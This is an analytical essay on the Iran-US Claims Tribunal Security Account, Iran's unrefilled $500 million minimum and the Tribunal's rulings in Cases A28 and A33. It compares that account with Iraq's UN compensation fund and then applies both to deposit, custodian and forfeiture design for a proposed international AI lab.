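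The Technical Agreement requires Bank Markazi to make the deposits as soon as it receives the depositary's notice. The refilling clause sets no deadline in days and no penalty if the central bank ignores the notice.

The minimum doesn't depend on the amount still claimed. If a single claim for $5 million remained, Iran would still have to keep $500 million in the account. The rule is very easy to apply because the depositary only has to check the balance. But the depositor has more reason to resent it each year, as fewer claims remain and the minimum stays the same.

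Awards often pushed the balance below the minimum in the 1980s, and Iran refilled the account each time. According to President Clinton's reports to Congress in the 1990s, Iran did this by transferring interest the account had earned and depositing the proceeds of oil sold to American buyers under Treasury licences. The last of these oil deposits came in October 1992.

On 5 November 1992, after the depositary had paid several large awards, the account held $253,628,936.74, about $246.4 million below the $500 million minimum. The depositary notified the other three banks by telex the same day. In January 1993 the American agent at the Tribunal wrote to the Iranian agent to urge "immediate steps". Iran took none, and that September the United States and the New York Fed filed a claim, which became Case A28.

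Iran later blamed low oil prices and the cost of its war with Iraq. The source of the earlier refills suggests another explanation. They came from interest that Iran couldn't spend on anything else before the account closed, and from oil that it could sell to Americans only on Washington's terms. Using that money was much easier than sending $246 million from the treasury to secure American companies' claims.

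### Case A28: Iran's arguments and the answers

The Tribunal heard the case in November 1999 and decided it in December 2000, more than seven years after the United States filed it. Iran's main argument was that the account already held enough money. Only two private American claims remained, and Iran put them at no more than $62 million before interest. Iran said that because the account's "sole purpose" was to secure and pay claims, a balance that could pay them all met the obligation.

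The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal replied that paragraph 7 clearly required $500 million, not just enough to cover the remaining claims. The arbitrators noted that the stated purpose included "securing the payment of" claims as well as paying them, and that the minimum balance was the security. They also saw a practical problem with Iran's reading, because nobody can know how much the remaining claims will cost without deciding them first, whereas an account's balance can be checked. The United States had similarly argued that a fixed minimum avoids prejudging claims that are still being heard.

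Iran and the United States disputed the size of the remaining claims. *Obligation to Replenish Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal Security Account* (2001), a note published by the American Society of International Law, reports that the United States had a counterclaim against Iran in another case, B1, with a face value well over $500 million. Iran argued that a counterclaim isn't a claim, but the Tribunal disagreed because a counterclaim could still end in an award against Iran.

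Iran also relied on changed circumstances. Oil prices had fallen, the war with Iraq had lasted until 1988, and most of the claims had been resolved. Iran argued that these changes should let it perform its obligation differently, not that they had ended it. The Tribunal held that the doctrine applies to treaties only in the narrow form set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which concerns ending a treaty or withdrawing from it. It added that Iran could have foreseen all three changes. The war was already under way when Iran accepted the $500 million minimum, oil prices were known to fluctuate, and the number of claims was bound to fall as the Tribunal did its work.

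Iran's most inventive defence was "approximate performance". The idea came from a 1956 opinion by Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, about South Africa's refusal to accept supervision of its rule over South West Africa, now Namibia. Lauterpacht wrote that when one party's conduct makes it impossible to apply a legal instrument literally, it should be applied in the way closest to its main purpose. Iran said the United States had damaged its finances by helping Iraq, attacking Iranian oil platforms and keeping sanctions in place. It argued that its years of deposits and an adequate balance were as close to full performance as anyone could fairly expect.

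The Tribunal doubted that international law contained such a principle, because Lauterpacht had written only for himself and the court had never adopted it. It also thought Iran had reversed the principle's purpose by using it to excuse its own failure to perform, when Lauterpacht had wanted to rescue an arrangement from a state that was obstructing it. Refilling the account was plainly possible, because Iran had offered to do it if the money ran short.

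Behzad Nabavi, who had led Iran's negotiating team in 1981, testified that Iran had offered the guarantee voluntarily, to show how seriously the new regime took its obligations. Iran's lawyers argued from this that the arbitrators should not hold Iran strictly to the offer. The Tribunal found that the two governments had bargained over paragraph 7 and that Iran had fully understood it. In the 1982 case about interest, Iran had itself assured the arbitrators that it would refill the account, so the interest did not need to be added to the security.

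### A breach without a remedy

The Tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. It let the United States bring the case without proving any loss, which helps a beneficiary because a shortfall harms nobody until an award goes unpaid. But it refused both remedies the United States had requested.

The arbitrators saw no need to order Iran to refill the account because they expected both governments to honour the Accords. Although Iran had by then been in non-compliance for eight years, they wrote that they could not assume that it would "remain in non-compliance in the future".

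In its other request, the United States asked the Tribunal to let it deposit any award it owed Iran in the Security Account until the balance reached $500 million. A $40 million award, for example, would have raised a balance of $254 million to $294 million, leaving a shortfall of $206 million. The United States argued that this would count as paying Iran, because Iran owned everything in the account. Iran objected that the Tribunal would be enforcing its own decisions, which the Accords gave national courts the job of doing. The Tribunal denied the request, again because it expected Iran to comply, and so never decided whether it had the power to grant it.

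Iran's agent had offered the arbitrators a pledge instead of a refill: if the balance was ever too small to pay an award, Iran would immediately make up the difference. The Tribunal said it appreciated the pledge and understood why Iran considered a refill unnecessary. But American claimants would have had Iran's promise to pay even without a Security Account.

### Case A33: a request to comply

Iran did not refill the account after the decision. In August 2001 the United States asked the Tribunal for an order in the old case, and the Tribunal refused within three weeks. The United States then began a new case, A33, which the Tribunal decided on 9 September 2004.

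Iran argued that the 2000 decision had gone in its favour, because the only binding part was the end of the last sentence, which turned down the American requests, and everything about Iran's breach was merely reasoning. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected this in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) and held that the finding of breach was also binding. Each further year without a refill continued the breach, so the United States could bring a new claim for the period since December 2000. The arbitrators had refused an order in 2000 only because they expected Iran to comply, and they admitted that this expectation "did not materialize".

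The decision states that "Iran is requested to comply". The arbitrators explained that they regularly phrased their orders as requests. They added that they had now done all they could to promote Iran's compliance.

The United States had thought an order alone might not work, and at the hearing it asked the Tribunal to suspend Iran's own claims until the account was full. The arbitrators said they had no power to do so, because the Accords had set up the Tribunal to decide claims. They also refused to make Iran pay the American legal costs of the earlier case, which the United States put at $100,000 or more. Twelve years after the shortfall began, the breach had cost Iran only its own legal fees.

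The American lawyers may have chosen the wrong remedy when they asked the Tribunal to suspend Iran's claims instead of asking again for permission to pay American debts into the account. The Tribunal had refused that permission in 2000 for the same reason it refused the order, but the reason no longer applied once Iran had disappointed the arbitrators. Iran's objection about enforcement, on which the Tribunal had never ruled, might still have defeated the request. But choosing which account receives a government's money is a much less drastic step than suspending its claims.

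The New York Fed could also have asked a judge in Amsterdam to order Bank Markazi to make the deposit, since the four banks had waived their immunity in such suits. Neither of the Tribunal's decisions mentions one. Perhaps Bank Markazi had nothing in the Netherlands worth seizing apart from the deposit.

### Does it matter, if every award was paid?

In the 2004 case, Iran conceded that it had not followed the letter of the Accords but argued that it had served their purpose by paying every award. Its agent told the Tribunal that no private American claim was left unpaid. In 2000, one of the Iranian arbitrators had complained that the majority was being "rigid and formalistic" towards a state that had kept its promises for twenty years.

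Iran's forecast was correct, since the account covered all the remaining private awards. Most commercial lenders would consider it excessive to require Iran to set aside another $246 million to secure claims worth $62 million.

But nobody could have been sure of this in 1992. If a claimant with a pending $300 million claim had gone on to win, the account would have paid about $254 million, and the claimant would have depended on Iran's goodwill for the other $46 million. Claimants who fear that the account may run out of money also have a reason to settle for less. The shortfall could therefore have hurt them even if every award was paid, and nobody could detect that harm from a list of payments.

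Obeying the rule would also have cost Iran far less than $246 million. Iran would still have owned the money and would eventually have received the interest on it. By refusing, it kept the use of the money in the meantime, which is worth something to a government short of foreign currency.

Iran's argument works only for a deposit that secures payment of damages, because only then does it make sense to ask whether the balance covers what the depositor might owe. If a deposit is subject to forfeiture, its size is meant to deter a breach, so no smaller balance is enough. In the river example, an upstream state that let its $100 million deposit shrink to $51 million would have cut the penalty for building the dam by almost half, and it could not defend itself by saying that the neighbour's farmers had only $30 million worth of crops.

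### American money for the Security Account

In February 1996 the two governments agreed to something very like the arrangement that the Tribunal later refused to impose. They settled several cases at once, including one before the International Court of Justice about an Iranian airliner that a US Navy ship shot down in July 1988. The United States owed $131.8 million under the settlement. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records how the governments divided it:

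- $61.8 million settled the airliner case.
- $55 million went to an account in Bank Markazi's name at the New York Fed.
- $15 million went into the Security Account. It included what was left in Dollar Account No. 2.

The $15 million was about 6 per cent of the 1992 shortfall, so the account stayed well below the minimum. If Iran had let the $55 million go into the account too, the settlement would have covered more than a quarter of the gap. Iran was evidently willing to have some of the settlement money in the account, but it wanted most of it elsewhere.

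The $43 million that Iran reported receiving in 2023 is harder to trace. Iran said it was payment, including interest, under Award No. 604, which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal issued on 10 March 2020 over Iranian property that the United States had failed to return after 1981. The award was for about $29 million and the return of some items, including a Stradivarius violin, according to an article from The Times that Mondaq reprinted in February 2026.

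China Daily's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023), a Xinhua report based on Iran's official news agency, does not name the bank or the account, and Otagh Iran Online gives only the city, The Hague. The account could be the Security Account, which is at a Dutch bank and holds money that Iran owns. American sanctions would also have made most ordinary banks reluctant to accept the payment. But Iran told its public that it had received the money, which would be an odd way to describe $43 million it could not yet spend. Unless one of the governments or the depositary identifies the account, the payment can't count as evidence that anyone has refilled the Security Account.

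### What remains in the account, and why it is still open

The account's balance was below $500 million in September 2004. The account had paid the private awards by then, so there has been little reason for it to shrink further, and Iran has had little reason to add to it. The balance is probably in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but neither the two governments nor the Dutch banks appear to publish it, so outsiders cannot check.

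The account secures only awards against Iran, so Iran's claims against the United States do not keep it open. The Tribunal identified the American counterclaim in Case B1 as the obstacle to closing it. Iran brought that case in 1981 over weapons and services the Shah's government had bought through an American military sales programme. The United States counterclaimed in 1982 that Iran had broken its contractual duty to protect classified material supplied under the programme, as Wolters Kluwer explains.

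The arbitrators said in Case A28 that this counterclaim could lead to an award against Iran unless the United States withdrew it, the governments settled it, the Tribunal rejected it, or the Tribunal held that it could only reduce what Iran won. That holding would be enough for the account to close, since Iran would not have to pay anything on a claim that only reduces an American debt. The two governments argued over this possibility at length in the proceedings that led to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's interlocutory award (2004), issued the same day as the decision in Case A33. The duty to keep $500 million in the account remains in force until the president issues the final certificate.

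The main cases may still take years. The Tribunal held hearings on the largest of Iran's claims in 2019 and had not decided it by February 2026, when the Times article put the value of all the open claims at tens of billions of dollars. Most of the open claims concern the Shah's military purchases. War broke out later that February, and in November Iran was seeking far more in damages for the war, according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026). A general settlement between the two governments might close the account sooner than arbitration would.

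### Iraq's oil revenue and the UN Compensation Commission

Iraq paid about twenty times as much as Iran did, to creditors it liked no better, and it paid every award in full. After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for the direct losses that its invasion had caused. The Council created the UN Compensation Commission in Geneva to decide the claims and pay them from a fund. Iraq did not have to keep a minimum balance in the fund. Instead, the fund received a fixed share of Iraq's revenue from oil exports:

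| Period | Share of oil export revenue |
|---|---|
| December 1996 to late 2000 | 30 per cent |
| Late 2000 to May 2003 | 25 per cent |
| May 2003 to October 2014 | 5 per cent |
| October 2014 to April 2018 | Payments suspended |
| Rest of 2018 | 0.5 per cent |
| 2019 | 1.5 per cent |
| 2020 until the last payment | 3 per cent |

About 2.7 million claimants asked for $352.5 billion. The commission awarded about 15 per cent of that, $52.4 billion, to some 1.5 million of them. It made its last payment in January 2022, to Kuwait's national oil company, and the Security Council closed it the following month.

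In the early years, Iraq never handled the money, so the commission's income did not depend on Iraq deciding each month to comply. Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account that the United Nations controlled, and the commission's share came out before the rest was spent on food, medicine and other approved goods. Oil companies also paid directly into Chad's account in London, but they could stop when Chad asked them to. In Iraq's case, the Security Council had made it illegal for any country to buy Iraqi oil outside the UN scheme.

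That required a lot of force. Iraq accepted the Council's terms after losing a war, under sanctions that banned almost all its trade. It had no say in setting the 30 per cent share and only a limited chance to contest individual claims. It still refused for five years to sell oil on those terms, so the fund had little income until the end of 1996. It also smuggled out billions of dollars' worth of oil outside the scheme. Ordinary Iraqis went short of food and medicine while almost a third of the revenue from legal oil sales went to foreign claimants. No government would agree in advance to treatment like this, and the founders of a voluntary deposit could not impose it.

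Iraq's payments after 2003 are a better model. Saddam Hussein was gone, but Iraqi governments that had nothing to do with the invasion of Kuwait kept paying because the obligation came from the Security Council and Iraq wanted to end its special treatment there. When the Islamic State seized much of the country and the oil price collapsed in 2014, payments stopped for three and a half years, then resumed at a tenth of the old rate. Iran had also pleaded war and low oil prices, but its obligation was a fixed $500 million, with no procedure for a pause. A payment set as a share of revenue falls automatically in bad years, which gives the payer less reason to stop altogether.

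### How to fill the next account

The founders of a new deposit could try to avoid a shortfall like Iran's by taking a share of the depositor's revenue, deducting what the depositor owes from money due to it, suspending its benefits, or asking for a larger deposit at the start.

If Iran's oil exports earned $15 billion a year, 2 per cent of that would have been $300 million, enough to make up the 1992 shortfall in about ten months. But someone other than the depositor has to collect the money. For example, Japanese refiners could have paid 2 per cent of each bill to the Dutch depositary under a treaty between Japan and Iran. Iran could have avoided this by selling its oil to other customers, although it would have been hard to replace all its large buyers at once. The method suits a state that exports one commodity through a few channels. It would be much harder to apply to a state like Germany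 or Japan, whose export income goes to thousands of private companies.

*Set-off* cancels one debt against another. In the American version from Case A28, the beneficiary pays what it owes the depositor into the deposit. The depositor doesn't have to cooperate and pays nothing beyond what it has already promised, so this is probably the fairest of the four methods. But it works only if the beneficiary happens to owe the depositor something. The $454 million that the New York Fed returned to Iran in 1987 would have covered the later shortfall almost twice over, but Iran was still refilling the account then. The $1.7 billion settlement of 2016 was nearly seven times the shortfall, and the United States paid it to Iran in cash. By then there were no private claimants left to protect, and Washington seems to have had higher priorities than the $500 million rule.

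Suspending benefits would have put more pressure on Iran than the Tribunal's two decisions did. In one part of Case B1 alone, Iran claimed $1.43 billion for goods it said the United States had billed it for but never delivered. It would presumably have paid in $246 million if it had needed to do so to get a hearing. The Tribunal could not impose this condition because the Accords did not include it, so a new agreement would have to state it expressly. The suspension should apply automatically when the depositary reports a shortfall, since arbitrators who chose to stop hearing one side's claims would look biased. It works only while the depositor still wants something from the arrangement, so it would not deter a state that has decided to leave.

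A larger first deposit removes the need for refills, but it may be more than a state will accept. The awards to Americans came to more than $2.5 billion, according to the State Department. To cover that sum without refills, the Security Account would have needed all of the $2.038 billion that the United States transferred in August 1981, plus almost $500 million more. Iran would have had to forgo its $1.038 billion share of the transfer and supply the extra money itself, which it probably would not have accepted.

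The founders could reduce the burden by letting the minimum fall over time, as Iran wanted. The minimum might be $500 million or the face value of the remaining claims, whichever is less. With two claims worth $62 million left, it would have been $62 million plus interest, except that the American counterclaim of over $500 million would have kept it at $500 million. A beneficiary could lock up the depositor's money for decades with an inflated claim, so somebody neutral would have to estimate what each claim might plausibly yield. That estimate would involve some of the prejudgment that the fixed minimum was meant to avoid, but the arbitrators could make it provisional and err on the high side.

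These difficulties arise because the Security Account had to pay an unknown number of awards over many years. If a state forfeits its deposit once, for one defined breach, the amount can be set at the start and paid in full before the state receives anything in return. The deposit would need topping up only if its investments lost value or small penalties had reduced it. The other members could recover losses of that size by set-off if they owed the depositor regular payments, such as its share of the institution's income.

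## Who could hold the deposits of an international AI lab

Published plans for a joint AI lab cover in much more detail what members would pay in than what a member would lose by leaving. The plans go by several names. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) mentions a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium, and discusses shared research as an incentive for states to sign a safety treaty.

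### Money and exit in the published plans

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes an AI lab modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimates that the lab would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, funded mainly by core contributions. A board of national representatives would govern the lab, with votes partly weighted by each country's investment. The board would also define the terms of membership, so the largest contributors would probably have the most influence over what it costs to leave. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" share computing infrastructure and pool the long first stage of training.

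Forethought has drafted a plain-English treaty based on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Members would contribute money, goods or services. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founding members would together hold 15 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, and enforcing the agreement would require two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The United States and the other founders would together have just enough votes to penalise any other member.

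The draft has no clause on withdrawal, deposits or fines, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves enforcement to future work. Forethought relies on physical controls instead. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), and the leaders of those members would have switches to shut down the data centres.

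Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, come closest to proposing a forfeitable deposit, though not for a joint lab. They suggest that the United States could place money, other assets or computing power with a third party, and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today.

None of these proposals appears to name a custodian for a cash deposit.

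### What differs from 1981

In 1981 Iran funded the deposit and Americans collected from it. In a lab with seven members, each would make a deposit and could also collect from the other six members' deposits. This should make it easier to agree on fair rules, since no member knows which side of a dispute it will be on. But the members' economies would differ enormously in size. Forethought proposes both the United States and New Zealand as founding members, and a deposit of $20 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of American GDP but about 8 per cent of New Zealand's.

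The Security Account built its record through many payments, often in settlements that Iran had agreed to. A lab's custodian might hold deposits for 20 years without paying anything and then have to take $20 billion from a member that was fighting the decision, so nobody would know in advance whether it would do it.

Iran did not control the bank, the Tribunal or the dollar. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would own most of the lab's equity and host half of its computers, and it already controls dollar payments. Forethought worries that the United States might take over the data centres once the lab had reached its goal. An American government willing to do that would very likely be willing to forbid a bank transfer too.

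Contracts and invoices documented most of the claims in The Hague, but the breaches that matter most to a lab might leave very little evidence. If a member resigns and a year later a company in its capital releases a model as good as the lab's, the company may have used methods that its new engineers remember from the lab, or it may have found its own. Governments can also disagree about whether a state has left. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites North Korea as an example, because the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

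### The candidates

| Custodian | Several depositors | One large forfeiture | A very strong member | A disputed breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral central bank | Workable, but large deposits would swamp a medium-sized bank | Good, if a treaty obliges it to pay | Weak if the bank needs that member's currency or goodwill | Needs a tribunal's ruling |
| BIS | Good, since most members' central banks would already be shareholders | Untried against a shareholder | Mixed, since Western governors dominate the board | Needs a ruling, and would insist on one that leaves it nothing to judge |
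| World Bank | Good, once it keeps a ledger for each depositor | Untried, since its donors don't expect their money back | Weak if that member is the United States | Needs a ruling, because a committee of members would vote by alliance |
| The lab itself | Easy, since it already keeps accounts with every member | Suited only to small penalties | Very weak if that member hosts the lab | Worst, since the lab would be judging its own case |
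| Split among several | More paperwork | Good, since each custodian pays a smaller sum | Best, if the shares don't depend on one government | Needs one ruling that binds them all |

Since all five need an outside ruling, the choice depends mostly on how each would cope with the strongest member.

The choice is easiest for a lab of middle-sized countries. The BIS would probably be enough, because no single member could expect to bully both the bank and its other shareholders. If the United States were a member, at least its own deposit should be held outside Washington and in a currency other than the dollar, which rules out the World Bank for that deposit. If both the United States and China were members, the deposits would almost certainly have to be split between one custodian proposed by each, with the BIS holding the rest.

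The lab is a poor place for a large cash deposit, because a host state that takes over the building would probably get the money too. The lab could still collect small penalties by set-off.

Founders who trust none of these might try to do without a custodian. Some scholars have proposed "smart treaties", in which a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, holds the money and pays it out automatically. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, argues that the program would still need a trusted third party to report a breach. The deposit would also have to be in cryptocurrency, whose price might collapse. People can also interfere with a blockchain. In 2016, after someone stole $50 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, the people who run Ethereum rolled back the record to undo the theft. A great power that had just lost a $20 billion deposit might ask them to reverse the payment.

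### How large the deposit must be

A rough calculation shows how much the custodian's reliability matters. All the probabilities and sums in it are illustrative. Suppose that leaving in breach is worth G to a member, and that the custodian pays out as ordered with probability q. A deposit of D then costs the departing member qD on average. If the member simply compares averages, the deposit deters it only if

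D ≥ G / q

If G is $20 billion and q is 0.9, the deposit must be at least $22.2 billion. If q is 0.5, it must be at least $40 billion. In a lab with seven equal members, the members would have to deposit about $124 billion more in total with the less reliable custodian, and most of that money would belong to states that never meant to leave.

The formula assumes that the tribunal always finds the breach. If it does so only half the time, even the custodian with a q of 0.9 needs a deposit of $44.4 billion, because 0.5 × 0.9 × $44.4 billion is about $20 billion. A vague definition of breach can therefore raise the required deposit as much as an unreliable bank does. Larger deposits also make wrongful findings more costly. An innocent member accused of a breach, with a 2 per cent chance of wrongly losing $44.4 billion, has an expected loss of almost $900 million.

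Now suppose that any custodian fails to pay with probability 0.2. The deposit must then be $25 billion. The founders could leave it all with one custodian, in which case the member has a 20 per cent chance of losing nothing. Or they could divide it equally among three custodians that fail independently:

| Custodians that pay | The member loses | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three | $25 billion | 51.2% |
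| Two | $16.7 billion | 38.4% |
| One | $8.3 billion | 9.6% |
| None | Nothing | 0.8% |

The average loss is $20 billion whether one bank holds the deposit or three banks split it. Splitting it lowers the chance that the member loses nothing from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and the chance that it loses everything from 80 per cent to about 51 per cent. The split would matter to a government that hopes to escape the loss by pressuring a single bank, since it would now have to pressure three, but not to a government that compares only averages.

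This works only if the custodians fail independently. Suppose all three hold dollars, and there is a 15 per cent chance that the United States forbids the transfers, which would stop all three. If each custodian also has a 5.9 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons, its total chance of failure is still 20 per cent. But the chance that the member loses nothing is now just over 15 per cent, nearly nineteen times what it would be if the custodians failed independently. If dollar clearing accounted for the whole 20 per cent, three custodians would be no better than one.

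When the United States is the depositor, 15 per cent is far too low. If it would block a payment from its own deposit four times out of five, q is at most 0.2 and the deposit must be at least $100 billion.

In 1981 the parties split custody of the deposit, which is also different from splitting the deposit itself. The Security Account pays only if the Algerian and Dutch banks both act. If each of two such banks fails to act one time in five, a payment goes through only 64 per cent of the time, and the necessary deposit rises to $31.3 billion.

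### Whether cash can deter exit

Lehmann puts Iran's 1981 deposit at $3.95 billion in 2024 money. That is probably a little high for the $1 billion in the Security Account, since American consumer prices are about three and a half times their 1981 level. Either way, the sum is small compared with spending in the AI industry. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, published in Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the largest companies plan 2026 capital spending of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. At those rates, Amazon would spend $3.95 billion in about a week, and Meta in about ten days.

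A crude way to price a head start is to estimate what it costs to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Seven months of spending at Meta's and Amazon's rates comes to between $85 billion and $128 billion. If the custodian pays nine times out of ten, the deposit would have to be between $94 billion and $143 billion. Seven such deposits would total at least $660 billion, probably more than the BIS holds for all its customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027, so any sum the founders fix in dollars could soon be too small.

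A lab without the United States or China could manage with a much smaller deposit. *Middle power AI agency*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the big companies' spending dollar for dollar, so the research that a departing member took from such a lab would probably trail the frontier. A member that left with everything CFG's lab had learned in three years would save at most the €30–35 billion the lab had cost. A deposit of a few billion dollars might not cover that, but it could well persuade a member to give proper notice.

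Even an enormous deposit may not deter the strongest members. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could make a country so much richer that today's huge sums would seem trivial to it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though around €300 billion of its reserves were within reach of governments that opposed the invasion. Nobody had told Russia beforehand that it would lose the use of the money, and it may not have expected to. But a government that thinks its security or supremacy is at stake is unlikely to be deterred by the risk of losing money.

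The deposit only has to offset part of the gain from leaving, because a member that leaves also loses access to future research, its share of the profits and some of its reputation. If those losses are certain and worth L, the deposit has to be (G − L) / q. With G at $20 billion, L at $15 billion and q at 0.9, that is $5.6 billion, not much more than the 1981 deposit in today's money. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects reputation to restrain great powers more than material costs do, at least while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it.

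The founders could also ask for a deposit that gains value as AI does, such as the member's equity in the lab. If the lab succeeds, the equity becomes worth far more than the member paid for it, which raises the penalty for leaving. However, the equity's value would collapse if the departing member took most of the lab with it. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. A state could keep its chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them after a breach. Because the chips, unlike cash, would be useful to the state while on deposit, it might agree to leave them there indefinitely. The chips would go out of date within a few years, so the state would have to keep replacing them.

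Cash therefore suits the smaller breaches, such as leaving without notice or turning inspectors away.

### Clauses for a custody agreement

A workable agreement would need clauses like the following, each of which somebody at the table would oppose.

*Each member pays its whole deposit before it sees any restricted research, and members with more access pay more.* A uniform deposit would be either trivial for the United States or ruinous for New Zealand. Varying the deposit does let rich states buy access to the most important work, and small states will complain about that. But CFG already suggests membership tiers to protect sensitive technology, and a small country could join a lower tier for a modest sum.

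*A member forfeits its deposit if it leaves without twelve months' notice, refuses inspection during those months, or seizes the lab's computers or model weights.* The list omits secretly using the lab's methods at home, because arbitrators would struggle to prove it and a penalty based on suspicion would endanger innocent members. The duty to accept inspection partly closes this gap, since a member with a secret project must let inspectors look for it or lose its deposit. The lab should also stop sharing new research with a member on the day that member gives notice.

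*Five arbitrators, three of them neutral, rule within 60 days, and the lab suspends the accused member's access until they do.* The ruling can take that long because the deposit is already in custody and only the suspension is urgent. If the arbitrators clear the member, the lab can make up the computing time the member missed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a state only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify the matter, because those deadlines are meant to stop dangerous work quickly.

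*Three custodians under different governments each hold a third of every deposit, in currencies that the depositor does not issue, and each pays on the tribunal's ruling without waiting for the others.* This requires three sets of treaties, immunities and sanctions licences. The Netherlands concluded its three treaties in five weeks in 1981, and the second and third hosts could copy most of the first one's text. A more serious worry is that one forged or coerced ruling could empty all three accounts. A 30-day delay before payment would reduce that risk, and a similar delay would probably have saved the Czechoslovak gold. If the lab's members issue every major currency, the custodians would have to hold a basket of currencies instead of following the currency rule.

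*The deposit stays in custody for two years after a member leaves properly, and then goes back automatically unless a claim is pending.* Patell and Guest warn that a state could wait until it had its money back and then break its commitments. If leads in AI are still measured in months, two years should outlast most of the head start a departing member takes with it. Founders who expect the lab's secrets to stay valuable for longer could follow another of their suggestions and start the two-year period when AI reaches an agreed level of capability.

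*Forfeited money goes to countries outside the lab.* The remaining members appoint some of the arbitrators, so they should not profit from a guilty verdict, even though they suffered the breach and will want the money. Forethought would reserve a tenth of the lab's equity for countries in good standing, which among other things do not train frontier models without permission. The countries in good standing that are outside the lab could share the forfeited deposits too. Members with specific losses could still claim damages separately.

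*Losing its deposit does not give a state the right to leave in breach.* Without this clause, a rich state might treat $22 billion as the price of the lab's secrets, and perhaps a low one. Losing the deposit is the penalty for the way the state left, and the other members must be free to respond to whatever it does next, even though the state will protest that sanctions make it pay twice.

*A member that blocks a payment owes the same sum again, and the lab deducts it from that member's share of profits and computing time.* This would hurt most members, but not a host state that had already seized the lab's computers.

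*The host therefore keeps part of its deposit in AI chips abroad.* Patell and Guest acknowledge that a host with powerful AI might take the chips back by force. They offer a partial answer, which is that whoever holds the chips should destroy them as soon as the breach begins, so that the host would have to strike in two places at once. The idea is less far-fetched for a joint lab than for a single country, because Forethought would put half the lab's computers outside the United States anyway. If the American government seized the half on its own soil, the other half could be destroyed within minutes without a bank having to approve a transfer, though the government might still decide that half was enough.
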